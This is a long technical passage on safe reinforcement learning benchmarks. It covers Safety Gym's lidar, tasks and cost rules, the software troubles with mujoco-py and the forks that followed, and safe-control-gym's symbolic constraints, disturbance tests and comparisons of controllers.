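
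The program divides the full circle around the robot into equal sectors, 16 of them in the benchmark environments, each 22.5° wide. It then goes through all objects of one kind. For an object whose centre is δ metres from the robot, it computes

$$s=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{3-\delta}{3}\Big).$$

The reading s is 0 for any object 3 m or more away and rises to 1 as the object reaches the robot's centre. The program stores s in the sector that contains the object. If several objects fall into one sector, it keeps the highest reading, which belongs to the nearest object.

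With this alone, a tiny movement could shift a reading abruptly from one sector to the next. Neural networks learn more easily when small movements cause small changes in their input, so the program also writes part of the reading s into the two neighbouring sectors. If the object is a fraction a of the way through its sector, the next sector gets a·s and the previous one gets (1 − a)·s.

A hazard 1.2 m away and 30° round from the start of the first sector gives a reading of 1.8 ÷ 3 = 0.6 in the second sector. It lies a third of the way through that sector, so the third sector reads 0.2 and the first reads 0.4. If the robot turns until the hazard is exactly on the border between the first two sectors, both read 0.6, whichever sector the program assigns it to. The agent can also tell from the split roughly where in the sector the hazard is.

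Users can switch to "natural" lidar, which sends out one ray per sector and measures how far it travels. Ray and colleagues prefer pseudo-lidar because it behaves better for some objects, probably because natural lidar can miss small ones. With 16 rays, neighbouring rays are 78 cm apart at a distance of 2 m, so a 20 cm vase will usually fall between them. With either type, a pillar does not hide the hazard behind it, because the program looks for one kind of object at a time.

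Safety-Gymnasium inherited this method. According to its documentation, the agent gets only local readings and no map, much like a real robot. This restricts the agent very little in the smaller environments, because the floor is barely wider than the sensor's range.

### Three robots, three tasks and three levels

The benchmark suite has 27 environments, one for each combination of the three robots, the three tasks and three difficulty levels. The nine at level 0 have no constraints, and researchers use them to check whether an agent can do the task at all. The 18 at levels 1 and 2 test constrained learning. The environment with the Point robot and the Goal task at level 1 is named Safexp-PointGoal1-v0.

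| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Nothing unsafe | 8 hazards, and 1 vase that costs nothing | More hazards, and vases that cost |
| Button | Nothing unsafe | Hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons | The same, with more hazards and gremlins |
| Push | Nothing unsafe | 2 hazards, and 1 pillar that costs nothing | 4 hazards and 4 pillars, all with cost |

The numbers for Push come from the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, which took these environments over.

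The levels differ in the size of the area as well as the number of obstacles. In Goal, objects lie within a square 2 m wide at level 0 and 3 m wide at level 1. Goals are therefore further apart at level 1, which means each one gives more reward but the agent reaches fewer per episode. So an agent's return at level 0 does not show what it could earn at level 1 if it ignored the hazards. To measure that, researchers have to train an unconstrained agent at level 1.

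### One episode of PointGoal1

The program begins by placing the robot, the goal, the eight hazards and the vase, in that order, at random positions in the 3 m square. Each object is surrounded by a circle that must not overlap any other object's circle. The radius is 40 cm for the robot, 30.5 cm for the goal, 18 cm for a hazard and 15 cm for the vase. If the latest object's circle overlaps another, the program draws a new position for that object. After 100 failures it discards the layout and starts again.

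Hazards in Goal have a radius of 20 cm, but other objects only have to keep out of the inner 18 cm, so two hazards can overlap slightly. The robot always starts at least 38 cm from the edge of any hazard, facing in a random direction. The program does not check that a clear path exists, so eight hazards in a tight ring could just enclose the goal, although the chance of that is negligible. The square has no walls, so the robot can leave it and drive around the outside.

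The agent's first observation contains 60 numbers. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists 48 of them as lidar readings, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. The other 12 come from four motion sensors, which provide three numbers each. If the centre of the goal is 2 m away and a hazard lies halfway to it, the highest goal reading is 0.33 and the highest hazard reading is at least 0.67.

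The agent outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving. The program applies this command for ten small physics steps, then returns the new observation, the reward and the cost. If the robot moved 2 cm closer to the goal, the reward is 0.02.

If the robot continues straight at that speed, it crosses the hazard in about 20 steps and incurs a cost of 20, most of the 25 that Ray and colleagues allow per episode. It reaches the goal when its centre is within 30 cm of the goal's centre. By then it has earned a reward of 1.7 for the distance and 1 for the arrival.

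A robot that steers tightly around the hazard also earns 2.7, and its path is only about 4 cm, or two steps, longer. A single detour in PointGoal1 therefore loses almost no reward, whereas a safe agent in the 2017 circle task gives up most of the reward because the safe area is far from the best path. The hard part of PointGoal1 is reading the hazard sensors correctly and steering a robot with momentum past one obstacle after another. The robot's lidar reading for a hazard is 0.93 when the robot's centre crosses the hazard's edge, and by then it is too late to brake.

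The program then places a new goal at least 70.5 cm from the robot and leaves the hazards where they are. If the robot has pushed the vase, the vase stays in its new position, and pushing it incurs no cost. This repeats until step 1,000, when the episode ends and the next one starts with a new layout.

### The case for constraints as the standard

Besides their environments, Ray and colleagues propose constrained reinforcement learning as the main formal framework for safe exploration, though they don't endorse any one algorithm for it. They argue in part that a fixed penalty is hard to choose in advance. They also point out that safety engineers try to keep a system away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and a constraint expresses such a requirement directly.

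The Safety Gym paper rejects several other definitions of safety. Some researchers call an agent safe if its return never drops during training or varies little between episodes. But return measures how well the agent does its task, and a robot can do its task steadily while hitting people. Others call an agent safe if it can undo everything it does. This is sometimes a good rule of thumb in robotics, but it forbids useful irreversible actions, such as gluing two parts together, along with harmful ones.

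Multi-objective reinforcement learning also separates safety from the task, treating it as a second quantity to maximise. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, still favours constraints because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement no longer helps. A cost limit marks that point, and multi-objective methods have no standard equivalent.

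These are good reasons to describe safe behaviour with constraints, but they apply less to exploration, as Ray and colleagues partly acknowledge. The framework defines which policies are acceptable, but not how an agent can find one without breaking the constraint on the way. An agent trained only on fresh experience, as in TRPO, PPO and CPO, has to keep driving into hazards to learn their cost. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend methods that reuse past experience or learn a model of the environment, and they measure cost over the whole training run as well as for the final policy.

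### Who writes the cost function?

Critics of this approach point to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Reward functions that look right often contain mistakes that agents exploit. The critics argue that adding a separate cost function only moves this problem from the reward function to the cost function. Many safety researchers were trying to avoid handwritten specifications altogether, for example by training agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

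Safety Gym's cost function shows how easily a handwritten rule can miss unsafe behaviour. In zifanwu's copy of the code, a pillar produces cost only if the robot touches it, so in Push the robot can ram the box into a pillar without producing any cost. A hazard produces cost only when the robot's centre is inside it, so the robot can stand with its front half in the danger area. According to a comment in the code, spinning a vase should also count but does not yet. These omissions don't harm a benchmark, but all three would matter to someone writing the rule for a warehouse robot.

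Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn its cost function from people. They also conjecture that splitting the instructions into things to do and things to avoid makes the safety part easier to learn and transfer, and makes agents follow it more reliably. An algorithm designed to use some of the structure of its problem has fewer possibilities to search, so it usually needs less data. A reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, while the rule against hitting people still applies.

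The first part of the reply convincingly answers the objection that constraints depend on handwritten rules, although a cost function learned from people can also be wrong. The claim about transfer is plausible, but Ray and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. The rule against hitting people can be stated in the same words for any robot, but a neural network that learned it from videos of one robot arm would still have to recognise a person, and a blow, from the sensors of a different machine.

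The two transfer experiments suggested for Safety Gym would not settle this. In one, the task stays the same and the safety requirements change, as they do between levels 1 and 2. The other keeps the requirements and changes the task, to test whether the agent forgets how to meet them while it learns the new task. Both experiments test whether a policy transfers, and both give the agent the cost function.

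A third suggestion, which comes closer, is to hide the built-in cost from the agent, let it learn one from human judgements, and check the learned cost against the hidden one. This would measure how well an agent can recover a rule that someone has already written down, but no built-in cost in a simulator can show whether that rule captures everything people care about.

### Test layouts and action scales

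Safety Gym borrowed randomised layouts from CoinRun, but doesn't divide them into training and test sets as CoinRun does with its levels. An agent will practically never see the same layout twice, so it cannot get a high score by memorising layouts. But every layout of PointGoal1 has eight hazards of the same size in the same square, so a good score shows that the agent can handle new arrangements of these hazards, not how it would do in a more crowded layout.

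Ray and colleagues point out that users can easily add a train/test split. Safety Gym generates each layout from a numbered random seed and raises the number by one every episode, so a researcher could reserve a range of seeds for testing. A harder test would train the agent at level 1 and evaluate it at level 2. But if two papers each invented their own split, their results would be difficult to compare.

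Users can also remove the randomisation without changing the environment's name. In zifanwu's version of Safexp-PointButton1-v0, which adopts changes from an earlier project to speed up training, the buttons, the hazards and the centres of the gremlins' circles are in the same places in every episode. An agent can memorise this layout, which the 2019 design was meant to prevent, and its score is not comparable with one from OpenAI's version.

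All commands run from −1 to 1, but Ray and colleagues chose what a full command does physically through a mix of manual tuning and MuJoCo's defaults, and they warn that their choices may not be the best ones. This matters most for methods that replace each unsafe command with the closest safe one, because the scale, though tuned by hand for other reasons, affects which safe command is closest. Suppose Point is heading for a hazard and could avoid it by reducing its drive command by 0.3 or changing its turn command by 0.4. Such a method would brake. If the turning motor were twice as strong, the same turn would need a change of only 0.2, and the method would steer instead.

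## Safety Gym's dependence on mujoco-py and the forks that followed

Safety Gym builds and runs its scenes in the MuJoCo physics engine through mujoco-py, a wrapper library that lets Python programs use MuJoCo's C code. Safety Gym then returns the results in the format of the Gym interface. OpenAI wrote Safety Gym, mujoco-py and Gym, but no longer maintains any of them.

### How mujoco-py works

*Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) explains that MuJoCo keeps an entire simulation in two data structures. One describes the scene and the other holds its current state, such as the position and speed of every joint. mujoco-py gives Python programs access to both. Most of its code is in Cython, a language close to Python that compiles to machine code.

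OpenAI instructs users to download MuJoCo first and unpack it into a particular folder. mujoco-py then compiles an extension on the user's computer and links it to that copy of MuJoCo. After that, a few lines of Python can load a scene file, advance the simulation and read the joint positions. After each command from the agent, Safety Gym reads positions and contacts from MuJoCo's memory and uses them to compute the reward, cost and lidar readings.

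The compiled extension makes this fast. OpenAI's *Faster physics in Python* reports a 400% speedup for a tool that ran many simulations at once, mostly because the new version accessed MuJoCo's data more quickly. OpenAI removed that tool in 2018 because running several separate programs gave most of the same benefit, but it kept the direct access to memory. The wrapper can also draw images through OpenGL, a standard graphics interface, even on servers without a screen.

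In 2019, mujoco-py was the obvious choice for Safety Gym. OpenAI's robotics team maintained it, and Alex Ray, first author of the Safety Gym paper, is listed first among the package's contributors. Safety Gym depends on release 2.0.2.7, which was about six weeks old when the suite came out.

### How updates to other software broke it

Because mujoco-py compiles on each user's computer, a change to the engine, the compiler, Python or the graphics libraries can stop it from working.

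A compiled extension contains the exact location of each value in MuJoCo's data structures. If a new version of the engine inserts a value, everything after it moves, and the old extension would read the wrong numbers. In *Support for Mujoco 2.1.0* on GitHub, a user describes getting the wrapper to run with that version by regenerating part of the code and adding definitions by hand. Many users never got that far, because the installer stops if it can't find MuJoCo in the expected folder. An error report on GitHub shows one version of mujoco-py looking for a folder called *mjpro150*. The latest version needs *mujoco210*.

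Compiling mujoco-py causes trouble on Macs because Apple's default compiler does not support OpenMP, a system for parallel computing that mujoco-py uses. OpenAI's remedy is to install a different compiler and change nine settings. Ji and colleagues complain that mujoco-py needs specific versions of GCC, the usual compiler on Linux.

New Python versions caused difficulties even inside OpenAI. Gym's automated tests installed MuJoCo on Python 3.6 and 3.7 but skipped it on 3.8 and 3.9. When someone asked on GitHub why Gym did not move to a newer mujoco-py, a maintainer replied that the team had tried MuJoCo 2.0 and decided that fixing everything it broke was not worth the effort. Safety Gym's wrapper was made for MuJoCo 2.0, so OpenAI's two projects relied on different versions of the engine.

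Cython has changed as well. Farama Foundation's *Installation* page for a set of robot environments warns that older versions of mujoco-py don't support Cython 3. The version Safety Gym uses is very probably one of them. Someone who follows the 2019 instructions today may therefore get a compiler error even though Safety Gym, mujoco-py and the old copy of MuJoCo haven't changed.

Finally, installation can fail because the computer can't find OpenGL or GLFW, a library that opens windows. This can hold up even a researcher who doesn't need images. An experienced user can fix any one of these problems in minutes, but a beginner may run into several in a row and will face them again on the next computer.

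### From a licensed engine to a free one

Until late 2021, MuJoCo was proprietary, and users needed a licence from Roboti, which sold it. On 18 October 2021, DeepMind announced that it had bought MuJoCo and was giving it away as a precompiled library. Yuval Tassa and Tom Erez, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on MuJoCo, were among those who signed the announcement. TechTalks' *What MuJoCo’s acquisition means for DeepMind’s AI & robotics research* (2021) predicted that this would help scientists who were struggling with the costs of robotics research.

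Users could run MuJoCo's precompiled library for free, but they could not repair it without the source code. On 23 May 2022, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022) reported in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* that the entire code was on GitHub.

DeepMind's free release of MuJoCo helped Safety Gym only indirectly at first, because the release was version 2.1 and the suite's wrapper was made for 2.0. But Roboti's website offered a free licence for the older versions, according to the GitHub discussion of the move to 2.1. People could then run the 2019 software without paying, if they could get it to compile.

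DeepMind also replaced the wrapper. According to MuJoCo's *Python Bindings*, the engine has come with an official Python library since version 2.1.2, two small updates after the free release. A single command installs the library and a matching copy of MuJoCo, so users no longer need to download the engine separately or compile anything. An early version of *Python Bindings* includes notes on moving from mujoco-py, which users need because the two libraries use different commands. A program as closely tied to mujoco-py as Safety Gym needs changes in many places.

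### The last releases of mujoco-py and Safety Gym

The last release of mujoco-py, version 2.1.2.14, came out on 19 November 2021, according to Snyk's *mujoco-py* page. That was 32 days after DeepMind made MuJoCo free. Despite its number, this release does not work with MuJoCo 2.1.2. The project's deprecation notice, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mujoco-py* entry, says the package does not support any MuJoCo version after 2.1.0 and recommends the official library to new users.

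OpenAI did not date this notice, but it must have been written by 10 December 2023, when the repository last changed. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, listed the repository as open on 10 May 2026 and as archived, or read-only, on 30 May, with 427 unresolved issues. Ji and colleagues write that updates and support stopped after 2021, which is right about releases, but the repository was not archived until more than four years later.

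People still use the wrapper. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* page shows 20,650 downloads in one month, more than four years after the last release, though automated test systems probably account for some of these downloads. PyTorch's *MuJoCo installation* guide still covers mujoco-py for people with old code or computing clusters that require it.

In a separate notice for Safety Gym, OpenAI gives the suite's status as "Archive" and expects no updates. The notice was in place by 2 April 2023, when the repository was last changed. That date probably doesn't mark the end of development. According to Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI changed Roboschool, another of its discontinued simulation projects, less than six minutes later, which looks like someone tidying up a batch of old repositories.

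### Gym's new reset and step functions

In 2019, Gym's *reset* function started an episode and returned the first observation. Its *step* function returned four values, including an end-of-episode flag called *done* and the dictionary in which Safety Gym puts its costs. Since version 0.26, *reset* has also returned a dictionary, and *step* has returned five values because two flags replaced *done*. The *terminated* flag means that an event in the simulation, such as a fall, ended the episode, and *truncated* means that time ran out.

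The change helps algorithms that estimate future reward and cost. There is none of either after a fall that ends the task, but there could be more after a time limit, because the robot could have continued. Safety Gym's benchmark episodes end at a time limit of 1,000 steps.

Suppose an agent spends 25 of every 1,000 steps in hazards, and the algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99. The expected discounted future cost is about 0.025 × 100 = 2.5 at every step, including step 1,000. An algorithm that treats *done* as the end of the task would set this value to 0 at step 1,000, and so underestimate the danger in the last part of an episode.

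But the new format broke old programs. A training program that expects four results stops with an error if it gets five, and one written for the new Gym fails on an environment that returns four. A short adapter can fix this for Safety Gym by adding an empty dictionary to the result of *reset* and reporting the end of a benchmark episode as *truncated*.

An OpenAI maintainer once agreed on GitHub that outside administrators could improve Gym's upkeep, but said the company's security team was not comfortable giving them access. In 2022, the Farama Foundation, a non-profit, continued the software under the name Gymnasium. According to Ecosyste.ms, developers were still updating Gymnasium in September 2025. Safety Gym still loads the original Gym package.

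### Copies of Safety Gym and projects built in its place

GitHub listed 135 forks of Safety Gym in February 2024. This number includes every copy made with the site's fork button, even those nobody has changed, but not copies pasted into other projects.

One modified copy of Safety Gym has passed between research groups. The version in zifanwu's CAL, which changes the task by fixing the button layout, builds on changes by the CVPO algorithm's developers. According to CAL's installation notes, available on the code-viewing site uithub, users install the modified suite from the project's own folder and then follow OpenAI's instructions for mujoco-py. The fork therefore still depends on mujoco-py, which is hard to install.

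People have forked the wrapper too. Ecosyste.ms' *mujoco-py* entry describes a fork by aravindr93 that still has the old notice promising bug fixes and whose instructions stop at MuJoCo 2.0. The fork doesn't help anyone who wants a newer engine, but it is the right generation for Safety Gym.

Other developers avoided the problem by writing new code. In *Open Safety Gym*, riveSunder calls Safety Gym's dependence on MuJoCo "a significant lack" and uses the free engine PyBullet instead. riveSunder also wanted to learn PyBullet and to investigate whether separate scores for safety and reward are useful. According to its PyPI page, *mjx-safety-gym* is a reimplementation of Safety Gym that can run entirely on graphics processors. It needs Python 3.11 or later, while mujoco-py had trouble with 3.8.

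ALF, a training framework from the Chinese chip company Horizon Robotics, includes a loader for OpenAI's original suite and refers users to the mujoco-py instructions. This approach takes the least work for the developers, but every user has to deal with the installation problems.

Safety-Gymnasium departed the most from the original Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues redesigned it around the official MuJoCo library and Gymnasium's functions, and fixed some bugs.

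### Three repairs and their effect on scores

Ji and colleagues refer users to a bug report on Safety Gym for details of the bugs. They describe some of their repairs elsewhere, and the repairs vary widely in their effect on results.

One repair changed the declared range of the observations. Every Gym environment states the minimum and maximum of each number the agent receives. In a GitHub discussion, the maintainers of Safety-Gymnasium explain that Safety Gym declared a range from minus to plus infinity for every observation. They considered this inappropriate and changed it, so lidar readings now have a declared range of 0 to 1. Some training programs use the declared range to rescale their inputs, which is impossible if the range is infinite. The repair doesn't change the readings, so an agent whose program ignores the declared range should score the same before and after it.

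Ji and colleagues also adjusted the parameters of the Point and Car models to reduce the robots' excessive oscillation while moving. A shaking robot produces noisier sensor readings and follows commands less precisely, so it may clip a hazard that the agent was trying to pass. A steadier robot will probably make it easier for the same algorithm to keep the cost down. This is good for future research, but it means that Point scores in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium come from slightly different robots.

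The third bug came with the new interface. When researchers train on many copies of an environment at once, an auto-reset wrapper restarts each copy as soon as its episode ends. Gymnasium's standard wrapper handles the usual five results of *step*, but Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as a sixth. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, the developers fixed the wrapper in version 0.1.1 because the original had no cost. The fix mattered because a constrained algorithm that never receives a cost behaves like an unconstrained one.

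### What a fork can preserve

A fork can keep old scores meaningful if it fixes the versions of MuJoCo, mujoco-py, Gym and Python, as well as the compiler and graphics libraries. OpenAI's Dockerfile for mujoco-py, which specifies how to build a complete software environment, is a starting point. Tassa and colleagues point out that MuJoCo's results are deterministic, so in such a fork the same starting state and commands should produce the same motion as in 2019. Researchers could then rerun an old algorithm alongside a new one and compare them fairly.

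Changing the physics or the layouts makes old scores unreliable, especially Safety Gym's recommended scores, which are calculated relative to stored results from OpenAI's PPO training runs. Those runs lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. Suppose the stored return for an environment is 20 and an algorithm got a return of 16 in 2019, for a score of 0.80. If a fork's steadier robot raises every algorithm's return by 10%, the same algorithm gets 17.6 and scores 0.88 without having improved. The fork's developers would need to train PPO again and replace the stored results.

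Gym's maintainers prevented such confusion in their own robot tasks by changing the version number in each task's name. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the tasks became version 2 with a new generation of mujoco-py in 2018 and version 4 with the official MuJoCo library, so readers can tell from the name which scores are comparable. zifanwu's fixed-layout version of Safexp-PointButton1-v0 kept the old number, so readers can't identify its scores by name. All the algorithms in the CAL paper were trained on that version, so the comparison within the paper is fair.

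A benchmark is useful for comparing papers because everyone runs the same thing. Once OpenAI stopped updating Safety Gym, nobody was in a position to name one fork the official successor, so a fork could become the standard only if researchers adopted it. DSRL, a GitHub collection of 38 datasets for constrained reinforcement learning, uses Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Anyone who trains on these datasets will naturally test on the same suites, which draws more people away from Safety Gym.

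### Did mujoco-py cause the later suites?

Three complaints about Safety Gym arose at different times and had different remedies, so its troublesome wrapper alone does not explain the suites that came after it.

| Complaint | When it applied | Remedy | Suite that responded to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo needed a licence | Until October 2021 | A free engine | Bullet-Safety-Gym |
| OpenAI abandoned mujoco-py | From November 2021 | MuJoCo's official library | Safety-Gymnasium |
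| Gym changed its functions | From version 0.26 | A short adapter | Safety-Gymnasium |

Safety Gym's dependence on mujoco-py is probably not why safe-control-gym was created. Its designers published it in 2021, when mujoco-py was still getting releases, and they wanted to compare learned controllers with classical ones, which Safety Gym was not built to do.

Bullet-Safety-Gym was a response more to MuJoCo's licence than to problems installing its Python wrapper. Gronauer explains in a footnote that the original motive was most frameworks' dependence on proprietary software like MuJoCo, which a better wrapper would not have removed. The report is dated 24 January 2022, three months after DeepMind made MuJoCo free, and Gronauer welcomes the change in the same footnote. The suite's remaining purpose was to collect tasks from several papers in one place and publish baseline results for them.

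Only Safety-Gymnasium fits the popular account. Ji and colleagues list the replacement of mujoco-py first among four major improvements over Safety Gym, and say the wrapper slowed rendering on servers without a screen. They also added robots, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks, which replacing the wrapper did not require. A fork that used the official MuJoCo library and a short Gym adapter would have been enough to fix the software problems. The wrapper's abandonment was a good reason to rewrite the old code, but they probably built a new suite because they wanted new tasks.

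Benchmarks that used other physics engines were also exposed to the change in Gym. In a comparison on their package page, Ji and colleagues mark safe-control-gym, which runs on PyBullet, as lacking the new functions. Bullet-Safety-Gym also depends heavily on OpenAI's Gym, according to the installation notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

Safety-Gymnasium also has version problems. Its developers require exactly MuJoCo 2.3.0, Gymnasium 0.26.3 and version 2.1.0 of the game library Pygame. In their instructions, they rule out Python 3.11 because of Pygame, but mjx-safety-gym requires Python 3.11 or later.

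## safe-control-gym and constraints written as equations

An agent in Safety Gym has to drive into hazards before it can learn to avoid them. Control engineers usually start by writing equations for how a machine moves and which states are off limits, and a program uses these to compute safe commands before the machine has moved. A group at the University of Toronto built safe-control-gym to test both kinds of controller on the same simulated robots. They first posted it in September 2021, and Yuan and colleagues published the journal version in October 2022.

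The suite grew out of *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a literature review from the same lab. In it, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) found that no simulator served both reinforcement learning and control researchers. Existing environments with constraints didn't give the controller information an engineer would normally have, such as the robot's equations of motion.

### A cart-pole and two simplified drones

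The cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The system's state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed.

The other two systems are simplified quadrotors, drones with four rotors. The one-dimensional version only moves up and down, according to

$$\ddot z=\frac{T}{m}-g ,$$

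where z̈ is the upward acceleration, T the total thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The drone hovers when T equals mg. The two-dimensional version moves in a vertical plane and has a separate thrust on each side. It has to tilt to move sideways, and tilting costs it some lift.

Each system comes with two tasks. In stabilisation, the controller holds the robot at a target state, such as the pole upright and the cart in the middle of the track. In trajectory tracking, it follows a target that moves along a circle, a wave, a figure of eight or a square. Yuan and colleagues measure both with

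$$J=\tfrac12\sum_i (x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top}Q\,(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})+(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top}R\,(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}}) .$$

Here x is the state, u is the command, "ref" marks their target values, and the matrices Q and R set how much each deviation from those targets matters. J measures how badly the controller does its task, not how safe it is. Control engineers call J a cost, but "tracking error" is less confusing. A reinforcement learning agent can receive −J as its reward.

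### Equations next to the simulator

The free physics engine PyBullet simulates the robots. The suite also supplies the dynamics, the tracking error and the constraints as expressions in CasADi, an open-source program for symbolic mathematics. Because these are formulas, a controller can evaluate them for a state the robot has not reached yet, or differentiate them to find which change in the command would help most. The *reset* function returns the expressions in a dictionary, which an agent that learns only by trial can ignore.

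At every step, model predictive control (MPC) computes the sequence of commands that gives the lowest predicted tracking error over a short period ahead while keeping the robot within the constraints. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation. A safety filter checks each command from another controller and replaces any that would lead to a violation with the closest command that would not.

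### A limit on the cart's position

An example in the paper keeps the cart's position x between −1 and 1 metre. The suite writes every constraint as an expression that must not exceed zero, so this limit becomes

$$x-1\le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -x-1\le 0 ,$$

and both must hold at every step. Suppose the cart is at 0.9 m and rolls to the right at 0.2 m/s. The first expression equals −0.1, so the controller knows that 10 cm remain. The dynamics add that the cart will cover them in half a second, or 25 steps at 50 commands per second.

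The pole makes the cart harder to brake. Pushing the cart to the left slows it down but tips the pole to the right. The controller therefore has to make the pole lean left before braking, which it does by pushing the cart to the right, towards the limit. An MPC program can compute from the equations how early to start this manoeuvre.

A 0-or-1 cost for the same limit would not indicate how close the cart was to the limit, or that the agent made its mistake half a second earlier. The agent observes the cart's position, so it can learn the connection, but only after overrunning the limit many times.

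### Wrong models and disturbances

If the CasADi equations matched the simulation exactly, MPC would have an unrealistically easy time. Yuan and colleagues therefore let users disturb the simulation in several places:

- Physical parameters. The program can draw the masses, the pole's length or the drone's moment of inertia at random, while the equations keep their standard values.
- Commands. The program changes the force or thrust on its way from the controller to the robot.
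- Observations. The controller receives a false reading of the state.
- Dynamics. PyBullet applies an extra force to the robot, like a gust of wind. A second learning agent can choose these forces to make the task as hard as possible.

Disturbances to commands and observations can be white noise (a new random value at every time step), a step (a sudden change that stays), or an impulse (a change that soon ends).

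If the equations overstate the drone's mass by only 10%, a controller that relies on them sets the hover thrust 10% too high, and the drone accelerates upwards at about 1 m/s². If the position readings have noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a cart that appears to be at 0.97 m may already be past the limit, so the controller should leave a margin.

### The 2022 comparisons

Yuan and colleagues compared controllers from control theory and reinforcement learning. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical method, computes its commands from a linear approximation of the dynamics. GP-MPC, a form of MPC, learns from data how far its equations are off and keeps a larger margin where that estimate is more uncertain. It started from equations with parameters overestimated by 150%. The general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) received no equations.

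Before any training, GP-MPC was about as accurate as PPO and SAC were after roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. PPO and SAC eventually came close to GP-MPC on the cart-pole, and PPO also matched it at tracking with the two-dimensional drone. Yuan and colleagues concede that GP-MPC's advantage comes largely from starting with reasonable equations. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much practice such prior knowledge can replace than of which method learns better.

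The safe-control-gym paper measured the share of time each controller violated the constraints on the cart-pole. PPO with a safety layer, a neural network that learns to correct unsafe commands, eventually kept this share about as low as GP-MPC did, but needed far more training data. Plain PPO also violated the constraints less as it trained, but did not match GP-MPC. It could improve because a cart that stays in the middle of the track is also far from the limits, so reward and safety hardly conflict in this task.

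The task and the constraints conflict in a second test, where the drone has to follow a path wider than the constraints allow. GP-MPC gave up part of the path to meet the constraints, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to both follow the path and meet the constraints. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, also found that the safety layer can handle only one constraint at a time. On the cart-pole, with limits on both the cart's position and the pole's angle, it broke one limit while trying to satisfy the other.

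In the robustness tests, a wrong pole length affected LQR and GP-MPC less than it affected the reinforcement learning agents. Training PPO with many different pole lengths made it more robust. RAP, which trains an agent against a group of learned adversaries, performed well with noise on the commands but less well with a wrong pole length.

These results depend on tuning, and Yuan and colleagues did not try to find the best settings for each algorithm. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) criticises earlier drone studies that claim an advantage for reinforcement learning, partly because some compared it with a classical controller that lacked essential components. In the 2022 comparisons, the imbalance instead favours GP-MPC and LQR, which use equations that PPO is not given.

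### Do robust methods help?

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) used the suite for a more thorough test in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained PPO, SAC, RAP and RARL (a version of RAP with a single adversary) on an undisturbed cart-pole, then tested the agents with five shapes of disturbance, applied to the commands, observations or dynamics.

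The two methods designed for robustness did no better overall than the ordinary ones. PPO stayed almost perfect when a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons acted on the cart. All four agents failed quickly when a repeating wave distorted their observations. Training with noise mostly made PPO and RAP worse, even in tests with noise, and training PPO for up to 2 million steps did not fix this.

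However, Glossop and colleagues' score can favor agents that fail early, because they divide each episode's return by the number of steps before the agent fails. An agent that earns 0.9 per step and drops the pole after 10 steps scores 0.9, while one that wobbles through all 250 steps at 0.6 per step scores 0.6. The researchers noticed that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed sooner, so the rankings under strong disturbances are unreliable.

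### What the suite lacks next to Safety Gym

Both suites follow Gym's interface, randomise the starting state and report constraint violations separately from the reward. But the 2022 version of safe-control-gym has no lidar, pillars, vases or goals that change location. The agent observes the robot's state directly, and the limits are normally the same in every episode. A good result therefore shows that a controller can handle an unstable machine near a known limit, but not that it can navigate an unfamiliar layout.

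Some of Safety Gym's elements would be easy to write as equations. A hazard with its centre at (a, b) and a radius of 20 cm becomes

$$0.04-(x-a)^2-(y-b)^2\le 0 .$$

A vase would be much harder, because a planner would have to predict how it slides after every contact.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes safe-control-gym as more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving controllers from simulation to real robots, because it includes disturbances and symbolic models. Later work on real drones supports this.

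### Training behind a safety filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used the suite to train PPO to fly a figure of eight with a drone that moves in three dimensions. The drone had to stay in a space 5% smaller than the path and below 2 m/s in each direction. The path is 4 m across, and flying it in 5 seconds requires at least 2.5 m/s at the fastest point, so the drone cannot follow it exactly without breaking the limits.

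| Training method | Unsafe steps in training | Final return with filter (maximum 250) | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82.8% | 200 | 2.3 ms |
| PPO with the best fixed penalty | 67.0% | 210 | 2.8 ms |
| PPO behind a safety filter | 0.22% | 214 | 11.6 ms |

The third agent also lost reward whenever the filter corrected it, and began every episode in a state from which the filter could keep it safe. The remaining 0.22% occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a command. CPO and a safety-layer method did not learn the task at all, probably because it has many dimensions and is hard to do safely.

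The agent can come to depend on the filter. Without it, the third agent's return fell from 214 to 31. An agent with a tenfold penalty for corrections still had a return of about 211 without the filter, but it violated the constraints. In flights with a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, training with the filter raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375.

### Races for real drones

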